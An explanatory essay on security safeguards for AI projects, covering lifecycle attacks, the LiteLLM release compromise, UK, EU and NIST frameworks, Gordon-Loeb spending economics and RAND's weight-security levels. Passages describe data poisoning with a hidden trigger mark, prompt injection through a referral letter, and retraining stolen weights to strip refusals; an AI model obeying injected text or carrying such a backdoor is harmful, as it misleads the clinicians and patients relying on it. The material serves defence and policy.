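# Security safeguards for AI projects: choosing them in proportion to risk, reporting them publicly and defending them in an assurance case

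## Security safeguards, the AI project lifecycle and assurance cases

A security safeguard is a technical, physical or organisational measure that protects an AI project against attack or unauthorised access. It protects the project's assets, which are anything an attacker might steal, alter or disable, such as training data, code, passwords, access keys, a running service or the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Most of these assets exist in any software project, and most of the attacks on them are old. Machine learning also makes some new attacks possible. For example, a model gets its behaviour from data, so someone who corrupts the data can change what the model does without changing the code.

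An organisation that builds or uses AI has to decide how much protection to pay for, and often has to convince a regulator, a buyer or the public that it chose well. Three ideas have developed in response. Protection should be proportionate, meaning its strength and cost match the likelihood and severity of the harm it guards against. The organisation should report publicly on what it has done. It should also be able to defend its choices in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting.

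### The lifecycle and its attacks

The AI project lifecycle runs from design through data collection, training, testing, deployment and maintenance to retirement, but there is no agreed number of stages. The *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), its US counterpart and other agencies, have four parts. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has five phases, because it treats the end of a system's life as a separate phase. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) has 32 stages, with a new one starting wherever the likely attackers, the exposed assets or the means of access change. The seven stages listed above are enough here. The example is a hospital that is building a model to read chest scans.

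At the design stage there is little to steal, because the hospital has only a plan. The part that will matter to an attacker later is the list of permissions: which systems the model can read, which it can write to, and whose login it uses. If the model can write to every patient record, so can anyone who hijacks it. The safeguard is to grant the model only the access it needs for its job.

During data collection, developers gather the scans and the diagnoses attached to them. The typical attack at this stage is data poisoning, in which someone adds altered or mislabelled examples so that the model learns, for example, to classify a scan as healthy whenever a small mark appears in one corner. The UK government warns that developers who use public data will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. It advises them to record where each item came from and when they obtained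 it, so that they can check whether they used a source later reported as poisoned. These records limit the damage but don't prevent poisoning.

During training, engineers write their own code and import a great deal of code written by strangers. An attacker who compromises a popular software library reaches everyone who installs it. That happened in October 2026 to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface. Mateo Wang, one of the company's engineers, described the failure in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026). In May the company had accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system, which held an access token for GitHub, where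 the company keeps its code. The token belonged to the owner of the whole organisation and carried all of the owner's permissions.

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier in the week of the attack, the company had relaxed that rule to speed up releases, letting any two engineers trigger and approve one. By then the attacker held two engineers' tokens. Wang adds that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, though this would have been easier to notice. The malicious version went out on 21 October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that the security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package, which stayed on the main Python index for about two hours. The attacker was trying stolen cloud logins within four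 and a half hours of the upload.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends signed software packages and scans of imported code at this stage. A signature would not have protected LiteLLM's users, because the company's own release system built and published the malicious version. Revoking a key that the company already knew it had exposed is a much more routine safeguard, and it would have stopped the attack.

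Once training ends, the main asset to protect is the file of model weights, because anyone who copies it has the model. More people handle this file during testing than before, including some contractors. The NCSC advises developers to compute a cryptographic hash of the weights as soon as training finishes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so it exposes tampering, but it doesn't protect against theft because an exact copy has the same hash. To guard against theft, the hospital needs to keep the weights in a separate environment that only a short list of people can access. It also needs to protect the test results, since a list of the model's failures would help an attacker.

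Suppose the hospital now deploys its model alongside a language model, which drafts a report from the scan and the referral letter. The asset is now a running service, and the new attack is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in its input as an instruction. An attacker could hide a line in a referral letter that makes the system mark the case as routine. Filters catch some of these attacks. A stronger safeguard is to restrict what the system can do, so that it can draft reports but cannot file them until a doctor approves. These restrictions must be designed carefully because, as Batzolis and colleagues point out, an attacker can sometimes combine several permitted actions to produce a forbidden result.

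In maintenance, the asset is the channel that delivers updates. It attracts attackers because people install updates from a trusted source without inspecting them, often automatically. For LiteLLM's users, the October attack was a maintenance problem because the malware arrived as a new version of a tool they already had. The UK government recommends that developers treat a major update to an AI system as a new model and test it again from the start.

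People often forget the retirement stage. Batzolis and colleagues compared twelve earlier frameworks and studies and found that only two covered the whole lifecycle through to decommissioning. If the hospital replaces its model but leaves the old one on an unmonitored server, an intruder may be able to extract patient data from the weights, and old access keys may still work. If the hospital once published the model under a name that it has since given up, someone else can claim the name and publish a malicious model under it. The safeguard is to delete the data, weights and settings securely and to cancel the keys.

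### Security safeguards and misuse safeguards

A misuse safeguard, such as a filter that blocks answers about making weapons, stops people from using a working AI system for harm. These people usually have valid accounts, so security safeguards such as firewalls and access lists do not stop them. Batzolis and colleagues therefore separate such users from outside attackers, and match these users with different defences: checks on inputs, filters on outputs and limits on what the system may do. The two kinds of safeguard sometimes overlap. Prompt injection is an attack on the system, so defences against it count as security safeguards, but the software that catches an injected instruction may also catch a request for a weapon recipe.

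Misuse safeguards depend on security safeguards. A filter on answers typically runs on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without it. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests, but a thief with the weights can continue training it until the refusals stop. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, offer a rough parallel. CBS News reports on their risks in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Theft is arguably worse, because a developer who plans to publish the weights can hold back a model that would be dangerous without its filters, while a developer who expects to keep them private may be relying on those filters.

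An attacker can partly reconstruct a model or its training data by sending the model many questions and studying the answers. Limiting how many questions a customer can ask therefore protects the weights as well as discouraging abuse.

How much these safeguards matter depends on the project. A model that reads chest scans has few harmful uses, so the hospital has little misuse to prevent and worries about theft mainly because it could compromise patients' privacy. For a developer whose model could help someone attack a power grid, theft and misuse are nearly the same problem, because a thief could use the model to plan an attack.

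### Judging whether the protection is enough

Organisations record differences like this in a threat model, an explicit account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which routes they could use. The hospital's would probably list criminal gangs who encrypt files for ransom and employees who look at records they don't need for their work. It might leave out foreign intelligence services, but a leading AI developer's could not. Threat models become outdated, so the UK government wants developers to redo them whenever they add or change a setting that could create a security risk. LiteLLM made such a change when it relaxed its release rule.

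Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. It is never zero, and somebody has to decide to accept it. An external review is an assessment by people outside the organisation who have seen more than the public has, such as a hired tester with a login and a confidentiality agreement. The UK government recommends independent security testers but does not require them. Using outsiders does not guarantee a sound assessment. Powell and Oswald (2024), who designed an assurance process for UK national security bodies that buy AI, warn that the process can easily turn into rubber-stamping if the buyer does not look closely enough.

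An assurance case gives such reviewers a specific claim to examine, along with the argument and evidence for it. The hospital might claim that only six named engineers can copy the model's weights. It would argue that the weights exist on only one server, which accepts only those engineers' logins, so anyone else would have to break in. Its evidence would be a year of access logs showing no other logins and a report from an outside tester who tried for two weeks to break in and failed.

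The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, uses the same three terms in *Argument-based assurance cases*. Each part needs the others. In a 1998 doctoral thesis quoted in the Alan Turing Institute's *Pouring Your First Cup of TEA*, the engineer Tim Kelly wrote that an argument without evidence is unfounded and that evidence without an argument is unexplained. For example, a reviewer can learn very little from a year of logs without the claim that the logs are meant to support. With the claim in view, the reviewer can also object that an intruder skilled enough to get in might have been able to edit the logs.

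### Where the three ideas come from

Proportionality comes from risk management, where a manager lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each outcome is, and spends accordingly. *The SAFE-D Principles*, published by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, places proportionality above its other principles for responsible projects, as a "meta-principle" that helps a team decide which of them deserve effort.

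Public reporting comes from accountability, the idea that people owe an explanation to those their decisions affect. The NCSC and its partners list "radical transparency and accountability" among their priorities. Accountability is broader than transparency. The Alan Turing Institute accepts that full transparency may be wrong for a confidential project, and asks such projects for clear lines of responsibility.

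The word "assurance" started in accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), but the assurance case came from safety engineering in nuclear power, aviation and defence. The operator of a reactor cannot wait for accidents to show whether the design is safe, so the regulator asks beforehand for a written argument that it is. The University of York became a centre for this work and in the 1990s developed a widely used notation for drawing such arguments, as Burr and Leslie recount in *Ethical Assurance* (2021).

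Burr and Leslie, both at the Turing Institute, wanted to use the method for more than safety. They objected that audits and similar checks on AI come too late, after the important decisions have been made. They proposed keeping the safety engineers' form of argument but changing the claim at the top, for example to one about fairness, and building the case as the project went along. At each stage, the team considers what the goal requires, acts on it, and keeps a record of the action as evidence. Their example is a hospital tool that ranks incoming patients by their risk of getting worse. Suppose that many local people have poor working conditions and the planned data contain no measure of this. A team that notices the gap during planning can still collect different data, while an auditor who finds it after launch can only record it.

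Regulation may have the same weakness. Batzolis and colleagues sorted provisions from the EU's AI Act, a US government risk framework and an international management standard by the stage at which each applies. Of the eleven that concern data and model-building, ten guide decisions and only one calls for evidence. All twenty-two that apply from the end of model-building onwards call for evidence. The researchers accept that others might sort some provisions differently. But if the pattern is roughly right, outsiders receive much more documentation about how a system runs than about the stages at which someone could have poisoned it.

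The Alan Turing Institute and York turned the method into free software, which they describe in the Institute's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*. A team uses it to draw its case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims about the project or system below, and evidence at the bottom. Teams can publish their cases, comment on one another's and reuse successful arguments as templates. The main claim can be about security, which the Institute lists as a possible goal alongside safety, fairness and explainability. The Institute's *SAFE-D Principles (text only)* (2025), a version of the principles written with the UK Ministry of Justice, explains that a public body might want such a case because unauthorised access to criminal justice records can put vulnerable people in danger. York has continued to work on safety, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli,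 Hawkins and colleagues (2025), sets out an argument that covers a whole AI system.

The Alan Turing Institute acknowledges that a rigorous assurance case takes expertise and time, and that how to keep one up to date as the system changes is still a research question. Security adds a difficulty that the platform's founding examples, which deal with fairness and explainability, hardly address. Attackers look for gaps in the argument that a system is secure, and they may have read the published case first.

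### What people disagree about

Almost everyone agrees that AI projects need protection, but people disagree about, among other things, how much is enough. The UK government requires "proportionate" protection for confidential weights, but a hospital and the largest AI developer could both claim to meet that requirement while doing entirely different things. It is not obvious whether the level of protection should be based on a fixed minimum, the expected loss or the strength of the most likely attacker.

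People also disagree about how much to disclose. Two days after it was attacked, LiteLLM published the attack chain, including unflattering details, which other companies can learn from. But Batzolis and colleagues warn that even a record of where data came from can reveal sensitive facts about a project's infrastructure if it is too detailed.

There is no agreement on what form of demonstration outsiders should accept. The UK government lists audits, conformity assessments and mathematical proofs among the options, and expects organisations to combine several, with fewer for low-risk uses. An assurance case can include all of these as evidence, and its advocates think outsiders most need to see the argument connecting them. A sceptic can reply that a well-constructed argument may make weak evidence look better than it is.

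## Choosing safeguards from a common baseline and the expected loss

Most governments and standards bodies recommend that an AI project start with a baseline, a fixed minimum set of safeguards for every project of its kind. The organisation then assesses its own risks, adds safeguards where the likely losses justify the cost, and drops any that don't apply. A hospital with a chest-scan model and a bank with a fraud detector would start from roughly the same list and end up with different safeguards.

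People disagree little about the starting list of safeguards but more about how to adjust it, because someone has to decide whose losses count and when the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The UK code and its European successor

The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice has 13 principles. Most are familiar from ordinary software security, such as keeping an inventory of assets, controlling access, vetting suppliers, testing before release, issuing updates and keeping logs. Some provisions are specific to AI. For example, developers must repeat their checks on data whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback, and they must manage the extra risk from abilities the system doesn't need, such as processing sound when the job involves only images. The Code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, although the requirements bind only those who choose to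 follow it. It does not cover academics who build systems purely for research and never deploy them.

An organisation's duties depend on its role. A developer creates or adapts a model, a system operator deploys it, and a data custodian controls the data. The hospital would be all three. As a developer, it must train the model in a separate environment with restricted access. As a system operator, it must log what the system and its users do, and tailor its disaster recovery plan to attacks on AI. As a data custodian, it must ensure that the intended use suits the sensitivity of the patient records. Its radiologists are end-users, and the hospital must explain the model's limitations to them.

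Patients are harder to place in the Code's categories. The Code has a category of "affected entities", but defines them as people and technologies "not directly affected" by the system or by decisions based on it. Taken literally, this definition excludes anyone whose scan the model processes, probably because of a drafting error.

The word "proportionate" appears only once in the requirements, in the provision on confidential training data and model weights. Another provision has a similar effect, because it requires system operators to weigh several considerations when choosing controls, including "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Most of the other requirements apply whatever the risk. So the hospital must keep an inventory of its assets even if nobody would want to steal them, but it largely decides how strongly to protect the weights. The Code contains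 no test for when that protection is too weak.

It is stricter about third-party components. A system operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, share the justification with end-users, assess the risk, and add safeguards to reduce it.

In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan, and between 83% and 90% supported each principle. Respondents broadly agreed on the list of principles, but agreement is easier to reach when each organisation can set its own risk tolerance.

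The government always intended the Code to become an international standard, through the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). In April 2025, ETSI (2025) announced a first version, which expands the 13 principles into 72 items that an organisation can track. The full European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), followed in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard's wording is close to the Code's, including the single use of "proportionate" and the odd definition of affected entities, and one passage still refers to "the voluntary Code".

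The main change is the text's status. A buyer can write a European standard into a contract, and ETSI has a companion specification for assessing whether a system conforms. The UK government has promised to update its Code to match.

### NIST's baselines and AI overlays

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an older and more mechanical method, developed for federal agencies but available to other organisations. An agency first rates the harm that would follow if a system lost its confidentiality, its integrity or its availability. Each kind of loss is rated low (limited harm), moderate (serious harm) or high (severe or catastrophic harm), and the highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. Each rating has a matching baseline of safeguards, which NIST calls controls, drawn from a large catalogue. The agency then tailors the baseline by removing controls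 that don't apply, adding others and filling in blanks such as how often to scan for weaknesses.

The choice of baseline does not depend on how likely a danger is. This avoids much guesswork, but it also means that an unlikely danger and a daily one can lead to the same list of safeguards.

A leak of the hospital's chest scans would do serious harm, so confidentiality is at least moderate. If the model goes down, radiologists can read the scans themselves, so availability may be low. But an attacker who alters the model could make it miss tumours, and patients could die. Integrity is therefore high, and the hospital should start from the high baseline, even though it may have been thinking mainly about privacy.

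An overlay is a set of tailoring decisions that somebody has already made for one type of system. NIST has been developing overlays for AI since 2025, covering generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. It renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, so organisations that want to use the overlays now have very little to work from. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to issue the first drafts for public comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

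The outline shows how the method works. NIST starts with its own list of attacks on machine learning and matches each one to controls in the catalogue. It identifies the controls that an organisation should already have from the moderate baseline, and then tailors controls to two uses, predicting when machines will fail and screening job applicants.

A table in the outline lists eleven sample controls. NIST leaves the requirement unchanged in all of them, but adds explanation to each and a suggested setting to one. For example, the control on "least privilege" already requires that users have only the access they need, and NIST explains that for AI this should cover models and data pipelines as well as people. This is some evidence that AI security is mostly ordinary security applied to new assets, though the sample is small and NIST is also asking whether the catalogue needs new controls.

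The outline assumes that every AI system has a moderate rating, which would be wrong for the hospital. NIST intends to revisit the assumption.

### What the law counts as proportionate

The EU's NIS2 Directive sets security duties for organisations it classes as essential or important, mostly medium-sized and large ones in sectors such as energy, transport and health. It would cover the network on which an EU hospital runs its AI model, though it isn't specifically about AI. Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures. To judge what is proportionate, an organisation must take account of its exposure to risk, its size, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, "including their societal and economic impact". It may also consider the state of the art, relevant standards and the cost of implementation.

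These factors apply on top of a common baseline. The same article lists ten kinds of measure that every covered organisation must have, including incident handling, backups, supplier security and staff training. Some of the ten are themselves flexible. For instance, organisations must use multi-factor authentication or something similar only "where appropriate".

Under Article 20, an organisation's managers must approve the measures, oversee them and take training, and they can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules. National law on the liability of public institutions still applies, which could matter for a public hospital. Member states then fill in the detail. For example, the Irish NCSC's draft *NIS 2 Risk Management Measures Guidance* (2025) applies the baseline method by dividing measures into "foundation actions" for everyone and "supporting actions" that an organisation adds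 after a risk assessment. The Irish NCSC tells organisations to weigh the cost of each supporting action against its benefit, but gives no formula.

The AI Act uses a different test, requiring security measures for high-risk AI systems to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, these measures must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to fool the model, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 does not mention cost or the size of the developer. A related provision, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets small firms run a simpler quality management system, but they must still reach the required level of protection.

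Here the provider of the system makes the first judgement, and a conformity assessment, in some cases by an outside body, checks it. Technical standards should eventually make that judgement easier. A provider who follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, can presume that its system complies. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management. There is therefore still little technical agreement on what "appropriate" means.

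There is time to supply it, because EU legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The hospital's model would probably be in the second group, as a medical device.

A high-risk AI system also counts as meeting Article 15's security requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products of all kinds, and meets that law's conditions. The European Parliament and Council explain that this applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements, so a declaration that left out data poisoning should not be enough. For medical devices and similar products, the European Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people equally well and can replace parts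 of the AI Act.

The UK and EU rules differ most over whose losses count. An organisation that follows the UK Code measures cost against its own risk tolerance, while one under NIS2 must consider the effect on society. Simple economics shows that the difference can be large.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

None of these rules determines how much to spend on security. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) offers a way to calculate that amount.

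Their model describes a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting some information. L is the potential loss, which is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. The expected loss is therefore vL. The firm can spend an amount z on safeguards, which lowers the probability of a successful attack from v to S(z, v). Its net benefit is the reduction in expected loss minus the spending:

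[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers the probability of a breach, that each extra pound helps less than the one before, and that no amount of spending brings the risk to zero. On these assumptions, a firm should keep spending until the last pound reduces the expected loss by one pound.

To get a more definite result, they chose two families of formulas for S, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how well spending works. For both families, the best level of spending never exceeds vL/e, where e is about 2.718, so the firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss.

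The ceiling comes from diminishing returns. Early spending removes so much of the risk that an extra pound soon saves less than a pound. The ceiling depends on the formula. In the first family it is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1) of the expected loss, which is 25% when β is 1 and about 30% when β is 2, and it approaches 37% as β grows.

The model also implies, less intuitively, that a firm shouldn't always spend the most on its most vulnerable information. In the second family, highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. Gordon and Loeb give an example with a potential loss of $400,000, in which the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Below that range the information is already fairly safe, and above it the spending achieves too little.

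*Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that mathematicians later extended the 37% result to a wide range of other formulas, but it still isn't a general law. Suppose a firm has an expected loss of £600,000, and the only useful safeguard costs £500,000 and stops every attack. The firm should buy it, and will have spent 83% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb point out that their result assumes a firm has no new fixed costs because it already has some security in place. The model therefore works well alongside a baseline that covers the basic equipment and staff, and helps the firm decide what to add to it.

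### What the hospital should spend

Suppose the hospital has trained its chest-scan model on patient records and has put the baseline in place. It expects somebody to attack during the period it is planning for. A successful attack would cost it L = £2 million for the investigation, legal claims and rebuilding the model. An attack would have a 30% chance of success, so v is 0.3 and the expected loss is £600,000. Suppose also that spending z reduces the chance of success to v/(1 + z/£100,000), so spending £100,000 halves it and spending £200,000 cuts it to a third of v. All these figures are invented.

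This formula belongs to the first family, with β equal to 1. The best level of spending is:

£100,000 × (√(0.3 × £2,000,000 / £100,000) − 1) = £100,000 × (√6 − 1) ≈ £145,000

This is below the general ceiling of about £221,000, and just below the stricter ceiling of £150,000 that applies when β is 1. The first pound the hospital spends reduces its expected loss by £6. After it has spent £100,000, another pound reduces the loss by £1.50, and after £145,000, by £1.

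But a breach would also hurt patients. Some would suffer fraud or distress, and others might get the wrong treatment because an attacker had altered the model. Suppose this harm comes to £6 million and the hospital never has to pay for it. L is then £8 million from society's point of view, and the same formula puts the best level of spending at about £390,000. The table shows both calculations, with each total being the spending plus the remaining expected loss.

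| Extra spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Total cost to the hospital | Total cost to the hospital and patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 30% | £600,000 | £2,400,000 |
| £50,000 | 20% | £450,000 | £1,650,000 |
| £100,000 | 15% | £400,000 | £1,300,000 |
| £145,000 | 12% | £390,000 | £1,125,000 |
| £200,000 | 10% | £400,000 | £1,000,000 |
| £390,000 | 6% | £512,000 | £880,000 |
| £600,000 | 4% | £686,000 | £943,000 |

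If the hospital raises its spending from £145,000 to £390,000, it pays £245,000 more and saves itself only about £122,000, while its patients gain about £367,000. A finance director who looks only at the hospital's accounts would refuse the increase, because it costs the hospital more than it saves.

### The case for starting from a baseline

Supporters of baselines argue that most breaches exploit ordinary failings, such as stolen passwords, excessive permissions and outdated software. For example, the attack on the open-source tool LiteLLM began with an exposed key that nobody had revoked. The attacker needed no special knowledge of machine learning, and an up-to-date inventory of keys might have prevented the attack. One incident doesn't establish the pattern, but there is reason to expect it, because attackers generally prefer the easiest route, and using a leaked key is easier than poisoning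 a training set.

The hospital's figures also show why the first measures matter most. Spending the first £50,000 reduces its expected loss by £200,000, while raising spending from £100,000 to £200,000 reduces it by only another £100,000. If a baseline consists of measures that every organisation would find cheap and effective, most organisations should adopt it without calculating anything. This helps a small clinic where nobody can estimate v.

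Baselines are also easy to check. An assessor can find out in an afternoon whether the hospital has an asset inventory, a recovery plan and a published policy for reporting weaknesses. Judging whether the hospital's protection is adequate overall is much harder, and two competent assessors might disagree.

The results of such checks can be shared with other organisations. The UK Code requires an organisation that uses an outside provider to investigate that provider's security, and NIS2 has similar rules about suppliers. A provider with hundreds of customers doesn't want each of them to investigate it separately, so it pays for one investigation and shows them all the result. Companies commonly rely on a few schemes for this.

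ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks, chooses controls, and explains in writing why it left out any control on the standard's reference list. An outside auditor examines the system and issues a certificate, usually for three years with yearly checks. SOC 2, which comes from the American accountancy profession, leads to a report instead of a certificate. An accountant examines a company's controls against published criteria, and only the security criteria are compulsory. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

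ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the approach of ISO 27001 to the management of AI. It also covers subjects outside security, such as an AI system's effects on people, so only part of what a certificate shows concerns protection against attack. A hospital choosing a cloud provider for its model would learn more about security from a Type 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, if it covered the service the hospital planned to use.

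### Objections and replies

One objection to these calculations is that the probabilities are guesses. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple procedure for finding them. The hospital has no data from a large number of similar hospitals to show that v is 0.3, and its estimate of how well safeguards work has no better basis. An organisation that wants to spend less can also choose probabilities that justify doing so.

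But a rough estimate is often good enough, because total cost changes slowly near the best level of spending. Suppose the hospital spends £145,000 and the true value of v turns out to be 0.6. It should have spent about £246,000, but its total cost is only about £42,000 higher than it could have been. If the true value is 0.1, the mistake costs about £44,000. If the safeguards are so much less effective that halving the risk takes £600,000, the hospital should have spent nothing extra, and the mistake costs about £28,000. NIST's method needs even less information, because it replaces probabilities with three grades of harm.

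This reply works for common attacks, where a careful estimate might be wrong by a factor of two or three, but it is much weaker for rare attacks, where an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without anyone knowing.

The objection that owners ignore harm to other people is, I think, more damaging to the method than bad estimates of probability.

If the hospital leaves the harm to patients out of L, the combined cost rises by about £245,000, more than five times the increase from misjudging v. That harm makes up most of the total, so the hospital can calculate accurately and still get the wrong answer.

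Defenders of the method reply that the law can make the hospital include harm to patients in its expected loss. If courts or regulators made it compensate patients in full, L would rise to £8 million and the hospital would choose to spend £390,000 out of self-interest. NIS2 instead makes societal impact part of the legal test and exposes managers to liability. Both replies have merit, but each depends on enforcement. The managers who weigh the harm to society also pay for the safeguards, and a regulator may not look at their reasoning until after a breach. The objection applies more strongly to the UK Code, because it is voluntary and refers to an organisation's own risk tolerance.

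Critics also object that a certificate can miss attacks specific to AI. An auditor might confirm that the hospital controls access to its servers, trains its staff and keeps backups, without asking whether anyone could have slipped altered scans into the training data. The organisation also chooses what the certificate covers, which may be the office network and not the training environment. And an AI system may change soon after the audit. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that developers keep updating and retraining.

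The usual answer is to improve the baseline. ETSI's standard already includes provisions on data poisoning, and ETSI has also published a method for automated, continuous assessment. NIST's overlays should eventually link particular attacks to particular controls. These improvements are sensible, but they take time. NIST published its concept paper in August 2025 and doesn't expect to finish until 2027, while attackers can use a new technique as soon as somebody discovers it. In the meantime, a customer can read the scope of a certificate and ask separately about the training data and the weights.

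Even with better data and stricter laws, the expected-loss calculation would be unsuitable for catastrophic losses. Gordon and Loeb exclude these losses because they assume a firm that cares only about average outcomes, which becomes unrealistic when losses are so large. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital facing a £2 million loss, but not for a developer whose stolen model could cause a national disaster.

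## Choosing safeguards by the attackers they must stop

Suppose the theft of an AI model could cause £100 billion of damage, and its developer can say only that the yearly chance of theft is between one in 10,000 and one in 100. The expected loss is then between £10 million and £1 billion a year. Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on spending, 37% of the expected loss, would be between £3.7 million and £370 million, a range too wide to help much in setting a budget.

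Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, propose that a developer first decide which attackers it must stop, then build whatever safeguards that requires. Several large AI developers have adopted versions of this method for models whose theft could be catastrophic. The method doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is, but someone still has to choose the attackers, and that choice includes an unstated judgement about cost.

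### Attackers and attack routes

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the method, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It covers only the theft of a leading model's weights, not poisoned data or misuse by customers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the resources and skill behind them. OC1 covers hobbyists, along with experienced hackers who try the same attack on everyone. OC2 covers professionals who make a moderate effort against whoever looks vulnerable. OC3 covers crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, grouped together because stopping any of them takes a similar investment, even though the defences differ. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies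 and state-sponsored groups, which can run more than a hundred of them a year. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The classes describe operations, so the same organisation can appear in more than one. A skilled criminal gang belongs in OC2 when it looks for easy victims and in OC3 when it puts serious effort into a single company.

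RAND lists 38 ways attackers could get a model's weights. They can run their own code on a company's machines, steal passwords, or find a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server. They can also eavesdrop, break into buildings, compromise suppliers, bribe or blackmail employees, or plant their own. Some methods are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The most extreme is a military takeover. Only five of the 38 are specific to AI, which fits the pattern in NIST's overlays.

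The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attack, based on how likely one operation would be to succeed against an average technology company. RAND then assigned each safeguard against a route to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route, and adjusted the results after more rounds of discussion. Eight routes are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company can ignore those eight unless it worries about states as well as criminals.

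The scores apply to a single attempt, but states can make many. If a developer faced 20 operations in a year and each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### The five security levels

Each security level is the protection a system needs against the matching class of attack, and it includes all the safeguards of the levels below.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Example of a safeguard |
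|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Staff log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | The company keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Staff use the weights through software that makes them hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are |
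| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Weights that are not in production use stay on a completely isolated network |

The levels become much more demanding towards the top. A company can get many of the SL1 protections just by using modern equipment and a good cloud provider, while SL4 includes vetting investors. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight, so that an attacker who knows a secret flaw in one layer still has to defeat the others.

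RAND also claims less for SL5, its highest level, than for the lower ones. A system at a lower level can "likely" stop the attacks that level is meant to stop, while someone could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system stops most of the attacks it is meant to stop. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

General security frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. RAND accepts that this may be fine for organisations that mainly risk their own money, but it argues for a fixed scale for AI developers. Developers who assess themselves can reach wildly different conclusions about how much security is enough, and the public may suffer when one of them is wrong. The hospital with the chest-scan model had a small version of this problem, since most of the harm from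 a breach fell on its patients. A shared scale lets a government ask which attackers a developer expects to stop, though it doesn't force the developer to protect the public.

RAND points out that extra spending against one category of attack does not compensate for a gap in another, whereas in Gordon and Loeb's expected-loss formulas each extra pound buys a little more safety. A developer could double its budget for software security and gain no protection against a spy who already works there. RAND therefore generally advises organisations to get one level working properly before they invest in the next, except where the next level includes measures that take years to put in place.

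RAND does not say which level any particular developer should reach, and it does not offer its lists as a standard for compliance.

### Protecting research secrets

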